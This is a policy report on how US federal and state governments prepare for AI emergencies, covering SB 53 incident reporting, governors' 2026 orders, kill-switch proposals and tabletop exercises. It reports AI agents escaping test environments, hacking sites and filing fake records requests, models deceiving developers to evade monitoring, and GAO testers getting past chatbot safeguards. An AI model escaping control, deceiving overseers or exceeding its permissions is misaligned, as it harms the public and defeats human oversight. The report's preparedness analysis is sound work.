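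CISA's recent experience with AI hacking tools supports this view. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a November 30 alert on software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. CISA said the tools had not changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploited, but had made attacks faster and let an attacker reach more organisations. The same defences still apply, though they are more urgent, and a new plan would not put them in place any sooner.

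For misuse, this argument seems to me to be nearly decisive.

Even a sound response plan can fail if there are too many victims for responders to help. Recovery firms were already turning victims away in October, and AI could make the shortage worse by letting attackers hit many more organisations at once.

The cyber plan is harder to apply to accidents and runaway agents. NIST, NSA and CISA, which would have to apply it, point out that an agent can cause a control incident without a cyber incident, by moving physical machinery, making payments or contacting people without permission. Under the plan, the FBI and CISA have assigned roles, but no one is responsible for understanding the AI model involved.

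Some researchers and organisations want governments to build dedicated capacity for AI emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made an early case for this, using loss of control as one of three scenarios. It borrowed methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats of unknown form and timing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, calls for emergency protocols written specifically for a general-purpose AI that human oversight no longer restrains. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also wants governments to prepare specifically for AI emergencies.

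The most detailed American proposal comes from Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report of November 2025. They mainly argue that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI but lack the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage the risks for the country. Voluntary sharing with the government was already proving difficult, and they expect it to get harder as openness becomes more expensive. To appeal to an administration that dislikes regulation, they also argue that preparing for a disaster protects the industry. A badly handled one could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

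The proposals would make CAISI the lead federal agency on AI risks and fund it adequately. A working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate policy, and agencies would write contingency plans for particular scenarios. The science office would also draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, to use if voluntary measures failed. The proposals for handling incidents themselves are modest. AI companies would help to revise CISA's existing playbooks and join the new warning centre, government and industry would hold regular exercises, and a review would follow each serious incident. Such reviews have become more pressing since the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members, and one bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI.

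The obvious objection to making CAISI the lead is that it is a testing and standards office, with no field staff to send to a county and no power to order a company to withdraw a model. In a crisis it could be formally in charge but unable to direct anyone else, as HHS was in the Crimson Contagion exercise. CAISI also depends on companies letting it test their models, and they may become warier of it if it would act against them in an emergency.

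Egan and colleagues can answer that an agency can lead on AI risks without commanding the response. CAISI could have one defined role within the existing system: working with the developer to find out what the model was doing and telling everyone else involved whether it was safe to switch the model off. The FBI, CISA and FEMA would keep their existing roles. This would take a page or two in the cyber plan and a similar entry in the general emergency plan, and would also give the Action Plan's supporters most of what they want. The two sides would still differ mainly over money and people, because defining the role does not help unless CAISI has staff who can do the work at any hour.

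### A reserve of experts

Few people can tell from an AI model's logs whether it is malfunctioning, under someone else's control or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and most of them work for the companies that build such models. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay senior researchers several times that.

Federal hiring is too slow to supply new staff for an emergency that has already begun. The average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Top-secret clearances took about eight months on average in late 2024. By those figures, an agency that advertised for a specialist on the day of an incident might fill the job in just over three months, and the specialist would then wait months longer to read the classified reports.

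In an emergency that threatens lives, the head of an agency may disclose classified information to a person without a clearance. Agencies can also appoint outside experts as temporary employees for up to 130 days a year. Much of what the experts would need is not classified anyway, since a model's logs are company secrets. But these exceptions work one person at a time, and an official has to know whom to call.

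In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, proposed a reserve corps of civilian technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year, about as much as a part-time soldier. The commission was thinking mostly of everyday government work. To use the corps in emergencies, agencies would also have to complete background checks, security clearances and contracts beforehand, keep a list of phone numbers, and run a drill or two so that members knew the incident command system. Members could then join a video call the same afternoon, whereas bringing in outside experts now takes months of hiring. The Army tried a small version in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including serving executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir.

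The Army's choice also shows the difficulty. The people who best understand a failing model are likely to work for its maker or a competitor, and federal law generally bars government employees, even temporary ones, from matters in which they have a financial stake. An agency could draw on universities, retired staff and non-profits such as METR, but Johnson notes that critics already think the companies rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups to test their models. Alternatively, it could let company engineers explain their own model while someone independent decided what to do, much as BP staff worked under the Coast Guard in 2010. Each company would also want to keep its engineers if its own systems were failing, a problem the National Guard also has with members who work in IT.

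A federal reserve of AI specialists would have one advantage over the Guard. When the same model fails everywhere, ten people who work out the cause can help all fifty states at once, so nobody has to divide them among states, as with ventilators or nurses. The reserve would help little with recovery, because someone still has to go through each hospital and city hall to check machines and restore records, and a few dozen specialists would add little to that work. The diagnosis also has to reach county emergency centres to be useful. The reserve would report to the agency that called it up, and a governor who wanted its advice would have to ask.

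## State AI laws and the governors' orders of 2026

The federal practices of October 2026 advise AI companies to notify the government when an agent gets out of control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required companies to report some incidents since January 2026. The reports go to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, which also runs the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law covers few incidents and gives the office little power to act on a report.

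### What a company has to report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result. (The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves.)
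- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

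These definitions leave out ordinary accidents. Suppose a faulty update made a frontier model recommend wrong doses in several hundred hospitals, and 60 patients died. The model was not stolen and did not deceive anyone, and giving a doctor bad advice is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. The company would probably have to report the deaths only if they counted as the result of a loss of control, a term the act does not define.

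The law also did not cover the escapes of summer 2026, which injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks leaving them out was a mistake. OpenAI, whose models had hacked Hugging Face, had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

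One argument for a narrow definition is that, if the summer's escapes were as numerous as some researchers suspect, a law covering them all would have overwhelmed Cal OES with reports, most of them about trivial events. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how to sort incident reports among the main choices California still has to make. However, an emergency office can sort near-misses by severity, as it already does with other reports.

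### One report's path through the state

Suppose a company discovers on March 1 that a model it had lost control of has caused a death in Fresno. It has until March 16 to tell Cal OES. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A call to the Fresno police on March 2 would satisfy the 24-hour rule, and Cal OES might not learn of the death for another two weeks.

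A fifteen-day reporting deadline is too long for managing an emergency. Colonial Pipeline returned to normal eight days after it was attacked in 2021, so a report on this schedule could have arrived a week after the fuel shortage ended.

The act requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The company does not have to list the customers who depend on the model or explain how to switch it off, which an emergency manager would want to know first. The company may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

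Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could be more useful than the incident reports because they arrive before anything goes wrong. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

Members of the public can use the same system. Cal OES must review reports from companies, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The act has no separate channel for a hospital or county that suspects an AI model is causing harm, so Cal OES would presumably not have to review their reports either.

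Cal OES may, but need not, pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Cities, counties, hospitals and other states are not on the list. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, because lawmakers feared that publishing them could endanger people or compromise a response. That is a good reason to keep a report from the public during an incident, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the county health officer who has to deal with the casualties. Cal OES could presumably send a county a warning that omitted the company's secrets, though the act does not require it to.

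A city cannot easily fill this gap because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, probably could not require them to call its emergency management department.

The law gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand more information or order it to stop using a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report. A governor could proclaim a state of emergency and try to use general emergency powers against an AI company, but Newsom's administration has since asked for explicit authority to shut models down, which suggests it does not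 want to depend on those powers.

### What Cal OES has published

The most visible result so far is the reporting portal, which companies and the public can reach through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of official reports was empty in August 2026. Until the first report appears, the public has no official count of incidents.

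The report may not reveal much, because Cal OES must combine the incidents and remove anything that identifies a company. If only two or three companies have reported, Cal OES might have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous. CalMatters (2025) described other complaints about the law, including that it does not address AI systems governments use to score people for benefits or flag them for fraud.

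Cal OES now pays the membership fee for any public body in California to join MS-ISAC, a warning network that could carry AI warnings to local governments. The Governor of California (2026) also announced a programme in August to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators detect and respond to cyberattacks. A water district that joins MS-ISAC could hear about a dangerous model the same day if Cal OES decided to tell the network, but SB 53 does not establish a link between Cal OES and MS-ISAC.

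### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported the terms of New York's law in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audits in the Illinois law when the governor signed it in July.

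| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

From January, New York could learn of an incident 12 days before California does, even if the company and the victims are both in California. A company would probably write one report to meet the shortest deadline and send it to every state that required one. New York's 72-hour deadline could then become the national standard without action by Congress, at least for incidents that meet New York's definition.

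The agencies that receive incident reports may differ more than the deadlines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that the law's oversight office would be in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. That department is used to supervising and fining large companies, but it does not run emergency shelters or talk to county emergency centres every day. Cal OES is experienced in emergency management but not in supervising companies. New York would need an agreement between the financial regulator and its emergency managers, and California would need a source of advice on AI models at short notice.

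Audits should help mostly before an incident, by finding weak controls. They could also give Illinois a small group of outsiders who already know how each company's systems work, though the first audits are more than a year away.

### The orders of September 2026

Within one week in September 2026, the governors of California, Virginia and Oregon, all Democrats, issued executive orders on AI. The orders followed the summer's escapes and reports that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. All three blamed the federal government for failing to act.

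| | Who leads on AI | What the order asks for | Part for emergency managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, N-9-26 | Government Operations Agency | Proposals to strengthen state AI law, including a shutdown requirement | Cal OES advises the lead agency |
| Virginia, Order 22 | A new "rapid-response" AI task force | A response to risks from AI, alongside new standards for data centres | Came in October, through a separate directive |
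| Oregon, Order 26-26 | State chief information officer | Safety standards for the AI that the state buys, and a view on a shutdown requirement | None in the governor's announcement |

#### California's shutdown proposal

Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. It gives state agencies deadlines and puts no new duty on AI companies. By May 1, 2027, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving independent organisations that check AI models for safety, and by December 1, 2027, it must set up a related scheme for AI auditors. The agency also had until November 16, 2026, to advise on four changes to the law:

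- placing independent inspectors inside the large AI companies;
- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind companies had recently reported.

Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch was a reversal for Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed a tougher bill that included one.

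The resulting report, published on November 18, recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would use this power if a company refused to contain a system itself. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, adds that companies would have to prove they can shut down their models. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, rather than 15 days. The report also proposes that the state license AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that auditors do not depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect. A METR staff member had told state senators that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay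 on good terms with the companies.

A shutdown order would not reach copies of a model outside the developer's control, and it could itself cause an emergency. If California turned off a model that hospitals in Ohio used for scheduling, Ohio would have to cope with a decision its officials had no part in. A good law would say who must be consulted or warned before a shutdown, and how much delay is acceptable when the model is doing harm. Cal OES is well placed to give these warnings because it already works with other states through mutual aid and knows what hospitals need when their systems go down.

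None of this is law yet. The Legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, reports that Newsom will issue another order the same week so that agencies can prepare for the bills before they pass. Newsom leaves office in January and many people expect him to run for president, so some of this haste may be political. But Becerra's support makes the proposals more likely to survive the change of governor.

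California can also go to court under existing law. The week the report came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks its agents carried out. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it will usually come too late to stop an ongoing incident.

#### Virginia and Oregon

*Executive Order 22* (Governor of Virginia, 2026) mostly concerns data centres. Beyer (2026), in *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*, notes that the order follows a months-long budget fight over the industry's tax exemptions and stops short of halting construction. A policy planning unit supports the order's AI task force, which Governor Abigail Spanberger's office says covers lost jobs, data privacy and cybersecurity. Despite the phrase "rapid-response", the task force is closer to a policy group than to a team that could be sent to a failing hospital.

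On October 23, Virginia Governor Spanberger ordered the secretary of public safety and homeland security to write a statewide plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks (Executive Directive 6, in Governor of Virginia, *October Releases*, 2026). The directive also creates a Cyber Consortium that includes emergency managers, universities and companies. The secretary and the AI task force will hold regular briefings with leading AI companies and compare preparations with other states.

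Days earlier, officials had learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted fake public records requests on a Virginia education department website. Nobody had hacked the site in the ordinary sense, and as far as the state knew, no sensitive information had leaked. A plan limited to cyberattacks might not cover a more serious incident of this kind. The briefings could prove more valuable than the plan because they would give Virginia's officials contacts at each company, but they depend on the companies' cooperation.

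Oregon acted as a customer. Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026), which reprints the governor's announcement, reports that the state's chief information officer must develop criteria for independent safety reviews of frontier models and judge whether a kill switch requirement is workable. A proposal for carrying out the order is due within 90 days, by December 22. Governor Tina Kotek must review every three months whether the order is still needed.

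Purchasing rules cover less than a law does. Oregon's standards, for example, would protect state agencies but not a private hospital in Portland. But any governor can use purchasing rules without waiting for a legislature. A state's next AI contract could require the supplier to report failures within hours, keep a staffed emergency line and help the agency return to an earlier version of the model. The state could also require its own agencies to keep a way of working without the system, since a kill switch doesn't provide one.

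### AI in state emergency plans

An emergency manager would consult the state emergency plan before any of these laws. California, Virginia and Mississippi show how far such planning has progressed, but they are not a representative sample. California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, Virginia's governor has gone furthest in involving emergency managers, and Mississippi has a detailed recent cyber annex. States that have done less work on cyber or AI risks are left out, so the three probably make the country look better prepared than it is.

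A California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill lists separate state plans for a catastrophic earthquake in Southern California, wildfires at the edge of towns, a pandemic, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen, the response could begin under the pandemic or biological plan. A failure of medical software fits none of the four, so responders would have to work from the state's general or cyber arrangements. Newsom's September order does not direct Cal OES to write a plan for AI.

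*Government Code section 11549.65*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires Cal OES to analyse, "as appropriate", how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties, and to give the results to the governor. This is the closest any of the three states comes to planning explicitly for a serious AI incident. But "as appropriate" leaves the timing to Cal OES, and the provision covers only the risk, without assigning roles for responding to an incident.

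A 2026 Virginia order on general preparedness lists "emerging technologies" as a hazard alongside disease, cyber incidents and violence, News From The States reports. Each agency with emergency duties must name a readiness coordinator, who would be useful in any crisis. "Emerging technologies" would plausibly include AI failures. The phrase gives coordinators little idea of what to prepare for, but it could at least cover an accident, which the alert levels in Mississippi's annex might not.

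States, like the federal government, could probably add to their existing plans instead of writing a separate one for AI. The missing details would fit on a few pages: how to reach each major AI company at night, which official can tell state agencies to disconnect a model, who should check whether hospitals can manage without it, and whose advice to trust about turning it back on. Virginia's new plan could include these under a broad reading of "AI-related cyberattacks".

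### The fight over federal override

Congress could override much of this, and the White House and many technology companies have wanted a federal law that would limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to block one.

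Supporters of an override fear fifty conflicting sets of rules. A company that must follow different definitions and deadlines in each state will spend time with lawyers that it could have spent on the incident, and the burden falls hardest on small firms. Supporters also regard the most serious AI dangers, such as bioweapons and attacks by foreign governments, as national security matters for the federal government to handle. Governors rarely see the relevant intelligence, and a state that ordered a model shut down could disrupt a service that federal agencies depend on. SB 53 partly accommodates this concern by exempting harm from lawful federal activity and giving way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

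Their opponents answer that states are acting because Congress has not. Kotek said that regulation would be "strongest and most effective at the federal level", and then ordered Oregon's own. In September Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, led a 26-state push for safety rules. *Oregon Leads 26-State Push for AI Safety Rules* (Megaw, 2026) reports that both Rayfield and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Most people in the dispute therefore want a federal law. They disagree about whether states should have to stop regulating before there is one, and whether it should let states set stricter rules.

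The fear that companies will face fifty different state rulebooks is premature. Only three states have passed frontier safety laws of this type, two of them modelled on the first, and the companies they cover are among the richest in the world. The concern could grow stronger if the next states copy less closely, or if California adopts shutdown powers that other states do not want it to use on their behalf. California itself preferred uniform rules when it barred its cities from regulating frontier developers.

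The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to override state AI laws without setting federal safety duties. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress is now likely to settle the two issues together, limiting state powers in exchange for federal safety duties. A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, is an early example. It would let the government block a model by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten. As of early December 2026, the laws in all three states still stand.

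For emergency managers, the important detail in any such bargain is who receives the reports. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and that rule need not require a company to tell California anything. A federal law could help everyone by setting a single definition, form and deadline, but still leave states worse informed than they are now. To avoid that, the law would have to require the federal agency receiving a report to send the affected states a usable warning within hours, and let them share it with their counties.

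## What exercises and preparedness studies have found

States and counties have had as small a part in rehearsing for an AI incident as in the federal plans. Several organisations have held tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Of the exercises with a published account, only one, in Fairfax County, Virginia, clearly included state and local emergency staff.

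| Exercise | Date | Format | Who took part | State or local officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first | June 13, 2024 | One session of four hours | More than 50 AI experts from federal agencies and companies | None on the published list |
| CISA's second | Later in 2024 | One session | AI companies and infrastructure operators, with federal and international partners | None mentioned |
| Fairfax County | January 30, 2025 | Presentations, then discussion of several scenarios | Public safety agencies, federal officials, AI specialists | Yes |
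| RAND's American series | Reports from 2025 and 2026 | 52 sessions of two hours | Policymakers, researchers, technologists, industry leaders | None mentioned |
| RAND's European series | Report in July 2026 | Three sessions | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | None mentioned |

### What happened in the exercises

CISA held its first AI incident exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir and about a dozen other companies worked through a simulated security incident in a system that used AI with the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. CISA also published the scenario in three parts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice to water utilities. Participants concluded that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, as Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*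 (2024) reported. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that the agency had to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to the field. "Incident," for example, could mean a threat to an AI system or to something an AI had built.

The second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The main published result of both exercises is the finished playbook, which covers almost only attacks on AI. CISA might have written a broader playbook if one of the scenarios had involved a model failing without being attacked.

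Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes the Fairfax exercise, which focused on the problems of a 911 centre. It took place at the county's public safety operations centre, where several emergency agencies share a building. The Center, an advocacy group in Washington, first gave presentations on what AI could do. Participants then discussed how existing tools could interfere with their work, with effects ranging from slower responses to long shutdowns.

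*Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (Reddish, 2025), an article by one of the Center's staff, reports that the main worries were large numbers of convincing fake emergency calls, stronger cyberattacks on 911 systems, and false stories that make people distrust responders. It recommends that departments call back to confirm any unusual order, in case the voice on the phone is fake, and decide in advance what to send when dozens of similar calls report an emergency that may not exist. Departments could adopt both measures within weeks, without waiting for a federal plan.

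In a survey before the exercise, 87% of emergency responders said they were slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their operations. By the end, the overwhelming majority of participants were significantly more concerned and thought such disruption could happen within six months. An advocacy group had spent the day explaining the dangers to them, so the change is poor evidence of how likely disruption was and better evidence that the subject had hardly come up at work before.

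RAND has run far more exercise sessions than anyone else, in a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. According to RAND, each session simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. One player acts as national security adviser and leads the others through the emergency (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

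The scenarios range from economic disruption to rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players most wanted people who could analyse an AI or cyber problem quickly, infrastructure that could withstand more damage, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a biological scenario proposed better disease surveillance and early warning, along with monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. State and local health departments do much of the disease surveillance in the United States, so they would have to build part of what the players asked for, but the Principals Committee has no seat for a governor who could say whether that was possible.

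RAND ran the same kind of exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with officials playing members of their national cabinets (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Like the American series, a cabinet exercise in Germany leaves out the states, although Germany's sixteen states are responsible for disaster relief. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to start assessing the hardest cases at once, though it calls its findings preliminary.

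### What talking through a crisis can reveal

A tabletop exercise is a good way to find missing contacts and unclear authority. Participants may discover that nobody has the developer's phone number, or that two agencies each expect to lead or each expect the other to. Crimson Contagion revealed similar faults in the federal pandemic plans. Because it was a functional exercise, in which staff use their real channels instead of describing what they would do, it could also reveal unanswered requests.

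Discussion exercises cannot show whether equipment works. Players can agree to shut a model down without learning whether the shutdown would succeed, how long a backup takes to restore, or whether a hospital's nurses can still manage on paper. These exercises are just as poor at showing how the public would behave. Drivers rushing to buy petrol made the Colonial Pipeline shortage much worse in 2021, and players in a two-hour meeting could easily have assumed that drivers would stay calm. The organisers also choose the crisis, so when RAND's players ask for a response plan, they are giving a considered, informed opinion about a problem someone else wrote, and they do not have to pay for the plan.

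Some of these gaps would take little effort to close. A county emergency centre could ring each large AI company's emergency contact on a Sunday night and record how long it takes to answer. A hospital could switch off its AI scheduling for one shift and see what stops working. The results then have to reach the people who need them, which did not happen after Britain's Exercise Cygnus.

### GAO's test of chatbots

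GAO tested AI products directly after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and one meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each of the four most-used chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to one scenario. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get a usable plan from each chatbot. GAO finished the report in October and released it on November 18. The report does not include the prompts or identify which company's chatbot produced which result.

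Each of the four chatbots took under 12 hours to produce plans that GAO judged workable after research, site visits and interviews with experts. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed material or suspended the account, but GAO got past these safeguards every time with common techniques. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that a third of them had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something safer.

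All the companies said that their products had improved since the test. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). It also objected to the comparison between models, which is fair because one test per chatbot is not enough to rank them. The test showed that the safeguards failed in all four attempts, but GAO did not give anyone the same task without AI, so the test does not measure how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

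GAO was writing about the chatbots, and the trade press took up what fire and ambulance crews should do about them, as Carey (2026) did for the news site FireRescue1 on the day of the release. Crews would respond largely as they do now. However, the number of people able to attempt an attack could grow, because GAO found that AI fills gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people. In one apparent case, Reddish notes, police said that the suspect in a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives.

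Suspended accounts may matter most to local police. A company that suspends a user over such requests could know about a threat before any police department does, but this helps only if the company tells the police. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. Senators could use that hearing to ask the companies how often they report such threats.

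### Earlier reviews, and what has changed

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, from July 2024, is the most detailed review of federal readiness. Akash Wasil and colleagues examined three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that was speeding up its own development escaped its developer's control, a foreign government stole a powerful model, and users bypassed a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would find out and what it could do.

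Parts of those stories have since come true in milder form. The evaluators in the first scenario feared that the system would soon hack its way out of the company's secure research space, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. GAO's staff got round the safeguards of four public chatbots, though they were not trying to make a biological weapon. The government has made less progress on the review's ten recommendations, including these five:

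| Recommended in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular emergency drills | CISA held two exercises in 2024, both on security incidents |
| Formal plans for particular AI emergencies | CISA's playbook covers attacks on AI; the October 2026 practices advise companies on agents that exceed their limits |
| A federal AI emergency unit | CAISI tests models and can advise other agencies, but has no field staff |
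| A clear division of work among agencies | The AI Action Plan assigned preparation and left command of a response open |
| Government auditors stationed inside AI companies | Still a proposal; California has been considering independent inspectors |

Federal officials also lacked a complete assessment of where AI could do damage. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and water had all submitted AI risk assessments, but none was complete. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security had yet to act on its recommendation to improve the guidance as of February 2026 and expected to finish by March 31, 2027.

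Somani and colleagues, whose RAND report appeared in July 2025, looked only at loss of control and found problems at three stages:

- **Detection.** Governments and companies had no agreed warning signs. They relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Once a company publishes a model for download, anyone can alter it and run it unobserved.
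- **Escalation.** Companies' safety frameworks disagreed about when to raise the alarm, and none of them set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough, particularly if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The report recommended a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protected channels for company employees to raise concerns, and regular drills inside the companies. Reporting has advanced the most, through the three state laws passed since then. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) states that the European Union has required serious AI incidents to be reported since August 2, 2026. The October 2026 practices made some progress toward a shared definition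 of loss of control.

There has been little progress on escalation. A governor could not use the severity scores that companies devise for themselves under the October practices to decide whether to open the state operations centre, and nobody has formally applied the federal cyber scale to AI agents.

### Which capabilities to prepare first

In a three-part pilot from August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried out a way to decide what a government should prepare without first predicting which crisis will come.

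One preparedness study began by building a library of nearly 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. It varied three yes-or-no features in each class and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. This method was meant to avoid a list that reflects the fears of the moment. An earlier American list of emergency capabilities was based on 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

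They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model already in use. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability: whether the crisis calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If the answer to the first is no, the rating stops. Otherwise, raters also score, on three-point scales, how much the measure would help and how much harm it would do to others.

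Finally, they compared the capabilities under several strategies, because governments differ in what they are willing to risk. One strategy favours any measure that helps without doing severe harm, and another counts only measures that would change the course of the crisis.

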